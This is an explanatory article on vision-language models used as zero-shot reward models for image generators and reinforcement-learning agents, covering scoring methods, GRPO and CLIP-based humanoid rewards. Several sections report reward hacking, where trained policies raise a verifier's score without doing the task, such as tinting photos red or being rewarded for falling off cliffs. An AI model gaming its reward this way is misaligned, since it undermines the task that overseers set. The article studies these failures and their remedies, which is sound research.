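# Vision-language models as zero-shot reward models: how well they judge visual tasks, and how noisy their feedback is

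## How a vision-language model's verdict becomes a reward

A vision-language model (VLM) takes text together with images or video, and returns either text or a measure of how well the text and visuals match. Researchers increasingly use VLMs to train other models. Given a written instruction and another model's output, the VLM judges whether the output satisfies the instruction. The training program uses that verdict as the reward, the number that training tries to raise. A VLM used this way is called a verifier, and it is zero-shot if it is used without further training on the task. The model that learns from the reward is called the policy. It may be an agent that chooses actions in a game or robot simulator, or a generator that makes images or video.

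Rewards for image editing are hard to write by hand. An editor might receive a photograph of a street and the instruction "make the car red". A programmer could write a rule that finds the car with an object detector and measures the colour of its pixels. But red paint looks brown at dusk, the street may hold two cars, and an editor that swaps the car for a different, red one would still earn the full reward. An instruction such as "make the driver look tired" would need a new rule that is much harder to write.

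Rules of this kind work for the properties they can check. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an image generator on the rules of GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts ask for, say, four giraffes or a bench left of a bear. For counting prompts the reward was 1 − |found − requested| / requested, so three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. The generator's GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. But *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a detector covers only objects, counts, colours and positions, and misses activities, materials, weather and much else that people ask for. Fixed rules can also become less accurate with newer generators. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GenEval's detector pipeline under-recognises their output. GPT-5.5 judged some images correct that the pipeline had marked wrong, including one for the prompt "Five cars on the street".

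Training produces too many images for people to check. To compare training with selection, Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, generated 258,048 images in about 100 GPU-hours. Three people supplied 6,371 labels. At ten seconds an image, labelling every image once would take about 700 hours. *NegT2IBench* (2026) reports that VLM judges take between 0.49 and 3.29 seconds per image, and they can run in parallel day and night. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the same two reasons for using VLMs in simulated robotics: hand-written rewards are often infeasible, and human feedback is expensive.

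### Two kinds of vision-language model

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) and similar models have two encoders. One turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned images moves the vectors of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. After training, a photograph of a red car and the words "a red car" should have vectors that point in nearly the same direction. A CLIP model only places images and texts in this shared vector space, so it cannot answer questions.

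Generative VLMs answer questions about images. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (Kumari, Wang et al., 2025) describes a common design in which a vision encoder converts the image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Another component maps those tokens into the space where the language model represents words. The language model then generates an answer from the image and the question. Before producing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and several of the scoring methods below use those probabilities directly.

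The two designs fail differently. CLIP encodes image and text separately and compares only the resulting vectors, and it tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", which CLIP's text encoder conflates. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that each vector holds the information about which attribute belongs to which object, but the image and text vectors are not aligned well enough for the comparison to use it. So an image of a red car beside a blue truck may match "a blue car beside a red truck" almost as well as its own description. On Winoground, a test that requires matching two images to two confusable captions, Lin and colleagues report that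 CLIP got every pairing right in 7.8% of cases. Chance is 16.7% and people reach 85.5%. Qwen3.5-27B, a recent generative VLM, reaches 75.5% with a single yes/no question per pair, according to *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026).

### Five ways of getting a score

Cosine similarity is the natural score for a CLIP-type model. It is the cosine of the angle between the image vector *a* and the text vector *b*, (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖). Rocamonde and colleagues used it to train a simulated humanoid. The score discards word order and information about which colour belongs to which object. It also has no built-in threshold for success, so a cosine of 0.28 doesn't by itself show whether the task was completed. The lighting and background of the scene change the score too.

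**The probability of "Yes"** from a generative VLM can serve as a score. Asking questions about generated images goes back to TIFA, in which Hu and colleagues had a language model split a prompt into questions with known answers. For example, "a photo of three dogs" yields "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". A second model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right. TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgments (1 would mean the same ordering), against 0.33 for CLIP's cosine similarity. But TIFA ignored the model's confidence, so a barely correct answer counted as much as a certain one. Lin and colleagues' VQAScore put the whole prompt into one question, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no.", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

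This probability measures how certain the model is that the image matches the prompt, not how closely it matches. A car with one door left blue and a fully red car in poor light might both get 0.7. A single question also doesn't show which part of a long prompt failed. Splitting the prompt into several questions helps with that but loses context. Lin and colleagues found that a later splitting method, given a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, produced the question "is the someone happy?".

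Ramos and colleagues compared the variants on current models. In the table, every row except CLIP's uses the same VLM, Qwen3.5-27B. The middle columns show rank correlations with human ratings on two sets of generated images, and the last column shows accuracy on captions that contain a negation.

| Score | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity (CLIP) | 0.168 | 0.300 | – |
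| Split questions, Yes always expected | 0.546 | 0.762 | 19.1% |
| Split questions, scored by agreement | 0.671 | 0.763 | 88.3% |
| One question on the whole prompt | 0.698 | 0.737 | 84.7% |
| Agreement and whole prompt averaged | 0.720 | 0.780 | 86.9% |

The 19.1% arises because the correct answer to a question is sometimes No. If the prompt is "a street with no cars", the answer to "is there a car?" should be No, so a score that counts only Yes as correct penalizes a faithful image. Ramos and colleagues put each question to the VLM twice, once with the image and once with the prompt alone, and use the probability that the two answers agree as the score. Averaging this with the whole-prompt score gave the best correlations, although on TIFA160 the lead over the best older method is within statistical error.

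The most obvious approach is to ask the VLM for **a written number**, such as a rating of an edit from 1 to 5. The program reads the digit and discards the probabilities the VLM gave each rating. Suppose the VLM gives 90% to "4" and 10% to "5" for one edit, and 55% to "4" and 45% to "5" for another. If it writes the most likely digit, both edits get a 4 and therefore the same reward.

**The expected value over number tokens** keeps that difference. The program multiplies each possible digit by its probability and adds up the products, which gives 4.1 for one edit and 4.45 for the other. *UniWorld-V2* (UniWorld Team, 2025) used the digits 0 to 5 and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. On a set of 800 edited images, the team checked how often each score ranked a pair the same way as human annotators. The written number matched the human ranking in 60.8% of pairs, the probability of Yes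 in 67.0% and the expected value in 74.7%. This is one test of one kind of task, run by the developers of the winning score, but the gap is wide. The expected value still discards the shape of the distribution. It is 2.5 whether the VLM splits its probability evenly between 0 and 5 or between 2 and 3.

**A choice between two outputs** needs no scale. The VLM sees two images for the same prompt and picks the better one. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) builds its reward for image generators from such preferences. A choice doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether either image is any good. If the prompt asks for a red car and the images show a blue one and a green one, the VLM still picks one. Comparing every pair among 24 images also takes 276 comparisons, while scoring each image takes only 24 scores.

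### From score to better outputs

Most of these generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. During training, developers mix real images with random noise in varying proportions, and a network learns to predict the way back towards the image. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator that Liu and colleagues trained, takes 40 steps by default. A generator can make several different pictures for the same prompt by starting from different noise.

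Reinforcement learning uses those attempts. The common method now is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models that solve mathematics problems. It works as follows.

1. Sample several outputs for one prompt. Liu and colleagues drew 24 images.
2. Score each output with the verifier.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
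5. Adjust the policy so that outputs with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each adjustment.

Suppose four attempts at the red car score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives values, called advantages, of roughly 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. If the verifier scores every attempt too low by the same amount, the advantages don't change, because subtracting the mean removes the error. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier because it can amplify noise. If all four attempts succeed and score 0.97, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.95, the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A gap of 0.02, which may be only noise, now affects the policy about as much as the gap of 0.8 did before. The UniWorld Team observed this problem with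 the instruction "change the car to red", which its editor nearly always carried out.

GRPO needs randomness in each sampling step and a probability for each step, but the usual sampler for flow-matching models is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. Liu and colleagues therefore added a little fresh noise at every step, in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images. They also cut the steps from 40 to 10 while collecting training images, which made training more than four times faster. The images were worse, but their ranking within a group was still usable as a training signal. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), the method has spread since mid-2025 to video, 3D and speech generation and to models that control robots.

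In reinforcement learning, the VLM is a black box that returns one number per output. Kumari and colleagues instead use the VLM's gradients. Because a VLM is differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of the right answer, and pass that gradient back through the VLM into the weights of the image editor. The editor then gets a direction for improvement from every image, without comparing attempts. This method requires access to the VLM's internals. It also requires an editor that produces fairly clean images early on, because VLMs judge noisy or blurry ones unreliably, so Kumari and colleagues use an editor that finishes in four steps.

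Best-of-N selection requires no training. The generator makes N outputs for one prompt, and the user gets the one that the verifier prefers. This can improve results substantially. In one case Bhatnagar cites, choosing among 2,048 images raised the GenEval score of the generator SANA 1.5 from 0.81 to 0.96. But every request needs the extra compute, and best-of-16 uses about sixteen times as much compute as generating a single image. Bhatnagar estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning would use less compute overall than best-of-16 after about 134,000 prompts.

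### How a verdict can be wrong

A false positive is a verdict that accepts an output that does not satisfy the instruction, such as an edit that paints the van behind the car red instead of the car. A false negative rejects an output that does satisfy it, such as a red car in deep shade. GenEval's detector produces false negatives when it rejects correct images from newer generators.

Either kind of mistake can be random or systematic. Random error varies between repeated or equivalent queries, and averaging the results reduces it. For example, the probability of Yes for one red car might be 0.8 under one wording of the question and 0.7 under another. Systematic error recurs whenever the output has a certain feature, so averaging does not remove it. A verifier that accepts any street scene with a large red object will accept the red van under every wording. Bhatnagar cites earlier work on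 a broader systematic error, the tendency of VLM-based scores to favour "yes".

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the verifier's score without doing the task better. For example, an image-editing model might learn to tint the whole photograph red if that scores well. Verifiers other than VLMs can be hacked too. When Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval's detector rules without constraining the policy, accuracy reached 95%, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77.

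Liu and colleagues otherwise used regularisation, a term or rule that limits how far training follows the reward. It usually keeps the policy close to a pretrained model, which would rarely draw a street bathed in red. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. With the penalty, accuracy again reached 95%, after longer training, and the quality score stayed at 4.01.

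## A simulated humanoid trained with CLIP

In October 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, using only CLIP's score for the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the reward. Earlier projects had first fine-tuned CLIP on robotics images or Minecraft videos, or had shown only limited success with written goals. This was the first clear demonstration that an off-the-shelf model could supply the whole reward from one sentence. Generative VLMs have since replaced CLIP in much of this work, but researchers still use the method, called VLM-RM (vision-language model as reward model), for comparison. It is also simple enough that readers can see exactly what goes into the reward.

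The humanoid is a jointed figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. At each step the policy moves the joints, the simulator renders a picture, and CLIP compares the picture with the sentence to produce a reward. An attempt lasts 100 steps. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, stores this experience and shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward over time. Each training run took ten million steps. Because every step is rewarded, the policy does best if it reaches the right pose quickly and holds it. The method therefore suits poses better than movements.

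### Removing the background from the score

Let **s** be CLIP's vector for the current picture and **g** its vector for the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1. The basic reward is their cosine similarity, which equals the dot product **s** · **g** because both have length 1. But **s** also encodes the floor, the lighting and the camera angle.

Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer an optional correction, goal-baseline regularisation. It needs a second sentence that describes the scene without the task, such as "a humanoid robot". With **b** as the vector of that sentence, again of length 1, the reward becomes

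R = 1 − ½‖α proj_L **s** + (1 − α)**s** − **g**‖²

Here L is the line through **b** and **g**, and proj_L **s** is the point on that line nearest to **s**. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far **s** moves towards that point. The double bars mean vector length, so R is 1 minus half the squared distance between the moved picture vector and **g**.

When α = 0, the picture vector is unchanged. The squared distance ‖**s** − **g**‖² expands to ‖**s**‖² + ‖**g**‖² − 2**s** · **g**, which is 2 − 2**s** · **g** because both vectors have length 1. Subtracting half of that from 1 gives **s** · **g**, which is again the cosine similarity. When α = 1, only the picture vector's position along the line counts, because its perpendicular component is removed.

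A toy example with three numbers per vector shows the difference. Suppose the first number measures standing, the second kneeling and the third background brightness. Suppose also that CLIP associates robots with bright laboratories, so the vectors for both sentences include some brightness, with **b** = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and **g** = (0, 0.8, 0.6).

| Picture | **s** | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
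| Kneeling, bright background | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kneeling, dark background | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Standing, bright background | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The two kneeling robots differ only in their background. At α = 0, one earns 1.00 and the other earns 0.28, less than the standing robot. At α = 1, both earn 1.00.

Real CLIP vectors are much longer, and no single coordinate represents the background. The line between two sentences' vectors may also miss something the task requires, which a full projection would then discard. Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune, and report that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

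This kind of regularisation changes the reward for each picture but does not constrain the policy, unlike the KL penalty that keeps an image generator close to its pretrained version. If some odd pose lies far along the line towards **g**, nothing in the formula keeps the policy away from it.

### Sensitivity to unrealistic rendering

Rocamonde and colleagues started with two classic control tasks. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, it drives a weak car up a hill by rocking back and forth. The usual versions end an episode when the pole falls or the car reaches the top, which reveals information about the goal. In CartPole, any positive reward would teach the agent to balance the pole, because longer episodes collect more reward. The team therefore removed those endings. The appendix also mentions a penalty for dropping the pole and a bonus for reaching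 the summit, but it is unclear whether the agents trained on CLIP's reward received them.

For most values of α, the agents succeeded in 100% of attempts at CartPole and at a version of MountainCar with realistic textures. Training failed with MountainCar's default graphics. CLIP's reward still peaked near the summit, but it rose and fell too irregularly on the way there to guide the car. With realistic textures and a strong projection, the reward rose roughly in line with the hill's height. So a verifier may recognise the finished task and still be useless for training, because an agent that starts at the bottom needs a reward that rises as it makes progress.

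Rocamonde and colleagues also recoloured the humanoid and its surroundings to look more realistic, and fixed the camera at a slight downward angle. With the original graphics and camera, the kneeling policy succeeded in 36% of attempts. New textures raised this to 91%, and adding the new camera position raised it to 100%. The physics and the sentence describing the task stayed the same throughout.

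This is probably because CLIP learned from captioned images found online, few of which look like a bare simulator. *ARM-FM* (2025) tried the method, including a baseline sentence, on MiniGrid, a set of puzzles in which a red triangle represents the agent and coloured squares represent doors and rooms. The agents made no progress on any task. *ARM-FM* suggests that the abstract graphics and CLIP's weak spatial reasoning may be to blame. The goal sentences may also have contributed, because they described past events, such as having picked up both keys, that a single picture may not show.

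### Eight poses and one rater

For the main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues wrote one sentence for each of eight poses and used the first wording they tried.

| Task | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | Seated, knees outwards on the floor, feet inwards | 100% |
| Standing up | Upright without falling | 100% |
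| Arms raised | Standing with both arms up | 100% |
| Doing the splits | Side splits, legs stretched on the floor | 100% |
| Hands on hips | Standing, both hands at the base of the hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | Only one leg touching the floor, in balance | 0% |
| Arms crossed | Standing, arms crossed and not merely touching | 0% |

All eight results use α = 0, the plain cosine similarity, so goal-baseline regularisation did not contribute to the successes. It also didn't fix the failures on the last three tasks, where α = 0.2 made little difference and higher values made the policy worse.

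The failures probably have two causes. A humanoid with its hands on its hips or its arms crossed looks much like one simply standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP cannot distinguish such poses. The policy would then collect nearly the full reward for the wrong pose, the same kind of false positive that affects game agents. The humanoid may also be physically unable to stand on one leg because its simulated feet are round, in which case even a perfect verifier would not have helped.

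The success rates depend on how the team selected policies and judged attempts. For each task, the team trained four policies from different random starting points, took the saved version with the highest CLIP reward, and recorded 100 attempts by it. One of the paper's authors estimated how many of the 100 steps in each attempt showed the correct pose. An attempt counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the steps.

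The 100% success rate for kneeling comes from 100 attempts by one selected policy, so it doesn't show how often training produces a policy that kneels. The rater also had a stake in the result, and no second rater checked the labels. Rocamonde and colleagues concede that the procedure is very basic and might be biased, and they published videos so that others could judge. The possible bias matters little for the splits, which a viewer can hardly mistake. The 64% for hands on hips is less certain because it depends on where one person drew the line between hips and chest.

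### Only the largest model was enough

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling task with four CLIP models of increasing size. The three smaller ones, RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, all produced policies with a success rate of 0%, even though ViT-H-14 has 986 million parameters. ViT-bigG-14, the largest public model at the time, produced policies with a success rate of 100%. The comparison used only one task and two training runs per model.

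Success rates alone would suggest that the smaller models had learned nothing about kneeling. To check, the team compared each model's scores directly with human labels, using a measure called EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, unrelated to the image-generation paper *EPIC*). For tasks with a single goal pose it reduces to

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between CLIP's reward and a label that is 1 for pictures of the goal pose and 0 for all others. D is 0 when the two agree perfectly and about 0.71 when they are unrelated. No training is necessary to compute it.

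The distance fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, but policy success jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. The distance therefore didn't predict the size at which the reward would become good enough to learn from. One reason may be that the labelled pictures all came from a policy trained with the largest model. A policy trained with a smaller model can reach poses that these pictures don't include, and the smaller model may score those poses far too high.

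In the same comparison, the baseline sentence brought the scores closer to the human labels for every model, and it helped the small models most.

A team at Google DeepMind reported a similar trend two months later. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house called Playhouse, and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. They turned CLIP's score into a yes-or-no reward in two steps. First they compared the picture with the goal sentence and with sentences for other goals, and converted the similarities into probabilities:

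p = exp(**s** · **g** / τ) / Σ exp(**s** · **g′** / τ)

The sum runs over all the sentences **g′**, including the goal. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If the picture has a similarity of 0.28 to "Gmail" and 0.24 to "Calculator", and τ is 0.01, Gmail gets a probability of about 98%. The agent earned a reward of 1 if p exceeded a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise. This gives CLIP a threshold for success, which a bare cosine lacks. Anything that raises all the similarities equally cancels out, so the other goals partly replace a baseline sentence. However, someone has to list other goals that make sense in the same environment.

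Larger models again gave better rewards. As CLIP grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it rewarded more of the real successes at a given rate of mistaken rewards, and agents trained on those rewards did better on held-out tasks. This evidence is firmer than a single rater's labels because the simulator records whether the agent lifted the object. CLIP's reward and the true reward never matched exactly, but they rose together. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, though it might have appeared in a longer run. The wording of the goal also mattered a good deal. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than an instruction to open the app, probably because captions on the web describe what a picture shows.

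### What later tests found

Later work has mostly tried to go beyond single poses. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a CLIP score to the ordinary task reward on HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks scored up to 1,000. The average score rose from 257 to 654 for simple balancing but fell from 648 to 15 for running. A runner passes through many poses, and one of them matches the word "running" best, so a policy trained to raise the CLIP score tends to hold that pose and stop alternating its legs. Scores also fell on both sitting tasks, even though sitting is static. Luo and colleagues used ViT-H-14, the size that had already failed at kneeling, and approximated its scores with a second model to save computation, so a larger CLIP model might have done less harm.

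One remedy is to give the policy a sequence of poses. In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) trained a robot arm to grasp and lift a cube, using a newer CLIP-type model and goal-baseline regularisation at α = 0.9. When a single sentence described the finished lift, the reward stayed almost the same throughout most of an attempt, and the policy never succeeded. With separate sentences for approaching, pinching and lifting, and a small network that learned when to switch between them, the success rate reached about 98%. Some of the guidance came from the simulator, which also gave a bonus for a real lift and whose distance measurements first taught the network when to switch. Ateş and colleagues found that raising α mostly widened the range of the reward and left its shape unchanged, perhaps because their background hardly varied.

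Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use a picture as the baseline instead of a sentence. Their score is

Φ = α · sim(current picture, goal sentence) − (1 − α) · sim(current picture, first picture)

where sim is CLIP's cosine similarity and α = 0.7. This α only weighs the two similarities against each other and has nothing to do with the projection above. The second term penalises pictures that still look like the start of the attempt.

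To test the score, Zhang and colleagues took four pictures from each of six successful robot episodes, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. A good score should rise at each of the 18 steps from one picture to the next. The CLIP score rose at 13, and the best alternatives rose at 12. These alternatives used a small generative VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to caption each picture and a text model to compare the caption with the goal. The captions sometimes described progress that had not happened, such as a peg being "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table. CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per picture, compared with 2 seconds for captioning.

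The speed advantage is real, but the lead in accuracy is a single step out of 18. Coin flips would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time. The score rose through all four stages in only two of the six episodes. The penalty also makes six of the 18 steps easier, because they start from the first picture. That picture is identical to itself, so its penalty is at the maximum, and almost any change in the scene lowers it. Every episode ended in success, so the test doesn't show whether the score would also rise if the robot knocked the cube off the table. When Zhang and colleagues later trained policies, they added the score to hand-written rewards, so those results don't show that the score would be enough by itself.

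CLIP did worse in a larger test. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 pairs of pictures for each of ten control, robotics and Minecraft tasks, and tested whether models could pick the picture closer to the goal. Gemini-2.0-Flash, a generative VLM, chose correctly 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the task. A mid-sized version of CLIP, used without any baseline, scored between 47% and 67% on nine of the ten tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemma-3-12b, which is also generative, never scored above 54%.

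Policies trained on CLIP's reward straightened a rope and scored at soccer in every evaluated attempt, although CLIP had picked the better picture in only 54% of the rope pairs and 56% of the soccer pairs. Chen and colleagues report results for the best saved version of each policy, which inflates the success rates. The same reward produced no successes on a task that involved carrying a glass of water.

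On the tenth task, opening a drawer, CLIP chose correctly in only 7% of pairs, which is a systematic error. But opening a drawer was one of the tasks CLIP tracked most reliably in Reward-Zero's test, which used a different simulator and the penalty for resembling the first picture.

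## Game and control agents misled by false positives

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested whether false positives harm a learning agent more than false negatives. Because the test games look like cartoons or abstract diagrams, the team first fine-tuned its reward models, CLIP and a video version called X-CLIP, on recordings of expert play paired with instructions. It used about 80,000 pairs for MiniGrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. X-CLIP did no better than CLIP, so the agents trained with CLIP. Since these reward models were fine-tuned, a zero-shot model may err at different rates.

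In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the agent climbs and jumps through rooms to collect keys and treasure. In the MiniGrid task, it must touch objects in several rooms in the right order. In Crafter, a survival game, it looks for food and water, fights off monsters and makes tools. The agent follows a list of written instructions in each game. The list for Montezuma's Revenge has 97 instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder".

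At every step, the verifier rewards the agent with the cosine similarity between its recent play and the current instruction. One version, Pixl2R, uses only the latest frame, while another, ELLM-, uses several. When the rewards for one instruction add up to 2.0, the program moves on to the next. A false positive can therefore reward the wrong behaviour and also help move the program past an instruction that the agent has not carried out.

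### What the similarity score overlooks

To find out what the score responds to, Huang and colleagues took recordings with matching instructions and altered one side of each pair.

| Alteration | What a sound score would do |
|---|---|
| Negate the instruction ("do not climb the ladder") | Fall |
| Play the frames in reverse | Fall |
| Join two recordings and their instructions, then swap the order on one side | Fall |
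| Join two recordings and their instructions, then cut half of one side | Fall |
| Rephrase the instruction without changing its meaning | Stay the same |

In all three games, altered pairs still earned high scores, even though the team had included similar alterations as counterexamples during fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to two faults. The first is state entanglement, where the score depends more on the wording than on the outcome. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words and may get similar vectors, although they lead to different game states. The second is composition insensitivity, where the score does not reflect missing steps or wrong order. An agent told to "tidy the room before leaving" could collect much of the reward by just leaving.

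Verifiers that did well on test recordings still made these errors during training. In Crafter, 98% of the pairs that the fine-tuned CLIP accepted were correct matches, yet agents trained on its reward did badly. The recordings show expert play, but a learning agent gets into many situations that an expert would not. If the verifier wrongly rewards one of them, training leads the agent back to it.

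### Rewards for falling off cliffs

Huang and colleagues mapped where agents received rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. The task was to fetch a key and leave the room, but the agents collected rewards across large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. They also tended to repeat easy actions, such as walking in the direction an instruction mentioned, and skipped jumps that needed good timing. In MiniGrid, the verifier also produced many false negatives, giving no reward to agents that had reached the goal, which the researchers attribute to the game's abstract shapes.

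The comparison agent was trained with DEIR, a curiosity method that rewards exploration and uses no instructions. All agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On a score that combines success rates on all the subtasks, agents with the Pixl2R verifier averaged 49% below the DEIR agent over the three games, and those with ELLM- averaged 41% below. The gap for Pixl2R was 78% in MiniGrid, 52% in Crafter and 18% in Montezuma's Revenge.

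PPO with neither curiosity nor a verifier performed 28% worse than the curious agent. Adding the verifier made the agents perform worse on average.

Verifier errors explain only part of the shortfall. In Crafter, the instructions also hindered the agent because they set out a fixed route to mining a diamond and didn't cover what to do when zombies attack. Models other than fine-tuned CLIP can also mislead agents with false positives. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that false positives from a zero-shot VLM led a simulated robot to collect more and more reward without completing its task.

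### Comparing the two kinds of error

To separate the effects of false negatives and false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with a program that read the agent's true position from the game, then deliberately added errors. The false-negative version removed the reward from x% of the subgoals. The false-positive version rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map, and this did more harm than removing rewards.

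The two percentages are hard to compare. If a map had 20 subgoals and 10,000 positions, an error rate of 10% would remove two rewards in one version and add 1,000 small ones in the other. Some of the difference may come from the number of errors rather than their type.

A second experiment in Montezuma's Revenge used another curiosity method, random network distillation (RND). The table's learning score is the area under the total reward curve, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher.

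| Agent | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | – | 0% |
| PPO, perfect verifier | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO, curiosity | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO, curiosity, perfect verifier | 0.608 | 100% |
| PPO, curiosity, small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| PPO, curiosity, rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Giving small rewards near each target reproduced the cliff problem, because an agent that fell could pass close enough to a target to receive one. Rewarding steps in any order was even worse. The last instruction was to walk left to the door, so agents kept going to the door without the key that opens it. Completing every step would have earned them more reward, but most agents never discovered this.

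Huang and colleagues treat curiosity without a verifier as the case of 100% false negatives, since a verifier that rejects everything adds no reward. The curiosity-only agent scored 0.550, far above the two agents with false positives. False negatives are tolerable if the agent has another reward to learn from, and here curiosity supplied one. PPO alone, with neither curiosity nor a verifier, never reached the exit.

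The table also shows that the agent learned more slowly with even a perfect verifier than with curiosity. The expert instructions led it down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, while the agent trained with curiosity found that it could jump straight to a rope.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) found a similar effect in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*. They trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target position and flipped some of its rewards at random. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as a larger share of its failures was rewarded. They reason that a false positive draws the arm back to the wrong place, whereas after a false negative it can still learn from other successes.

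Here too, equal error rates produce more false positives than false negatives when the agent mostly fails. If an untrained arm misses on 990 of 1,000 steps, a 10% false-positive rate gives it 99 false rewards alongside 10 real ones, while a 10% false-negative rate removes only one real reward. The same imbalance arises with real verifiers because untrained agents mostly fail, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false rewards than true ones.

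### A mathematical argument that proves less

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which treats the verifier's reward as an estimate, h(s), of the reward an ideal agent could still collect from situation s. The true amount is V\*(s). A false positive makes h(s) too high, and a false negative makes it too low.

In this framework, the gap between a policy and the best possible one has two parts. Regret is what the policy still has to learn about the altered reward, and bias is the error that comes from pursuing the altered reward in the first place. The bias has an upper bound:

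bias ≤ (1 − β)γ(B₁ + B₂)

B₁ adds up V\* − h, which is how much the verifier underestimates, along the path of the best policy. B₂ adds up h − Ṽ\* along the path of the current policy, where Ṽ\* is the most any policy could earn under the altered reward. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and β ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values giving h less weight.

If h is pessimistic enough, B₂ is zero or negative, and B₁ alone limits the bias. One false positive can make h too optimistic for this to hold. The agent may then visit overrated places more often and reach more of them as a result, which increases B₂. Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives widen the gap and slow learning.

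The experiments are better evidence than the theoretical argument, whose conclusion doesn't follow because it compares upper bounds and not the biases themselves. A bias of 0.1 is compatible with a bound of 0.2 and with a bound of 200. False negatives also raise B₁, and the argument leaves out regret. According to the theorem, the bias has no upper bound once false positives occur. But if h never exceeds 1 and no reward is negative, B₂ cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at the discount of 0.99 that the team used for Montezuma's Revenge. The appendix also contains an older convergence proof, which the team marks as deprecated because a reviewer found a problem with it.

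### Paying once, and less for frequent rewards

Huang and colleagues' remedy is a new reward called BiMI, for binary mutual information:

r = max(1[p ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

Here p is the verifier's score for the agent's recent play on instruction l, and q is a threshold. The term 1[p ≥ q] equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The last term, p(l), is the share of steps in the previous training round at which the verifier marked the instruction as fulfilled. The agent receives the reward only once, and the program then moves on to the next instruction.

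Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the instruction is to grab the key. In the previous round, the score reached 0.8 at 20 of 1,000 steps, so p(l) is 0.02.

1. The agent jumps near the key and scores 0.75. That is below the threshold, so the formula gives max(0 − 0.02, 0) = 0.
2. The agent grabs the key and scores 0.85. The reward is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.
3. For another instruction, to walk right, the score had reached the threshold at 600 of 1,000 steps. A score of 0.85 now earns only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

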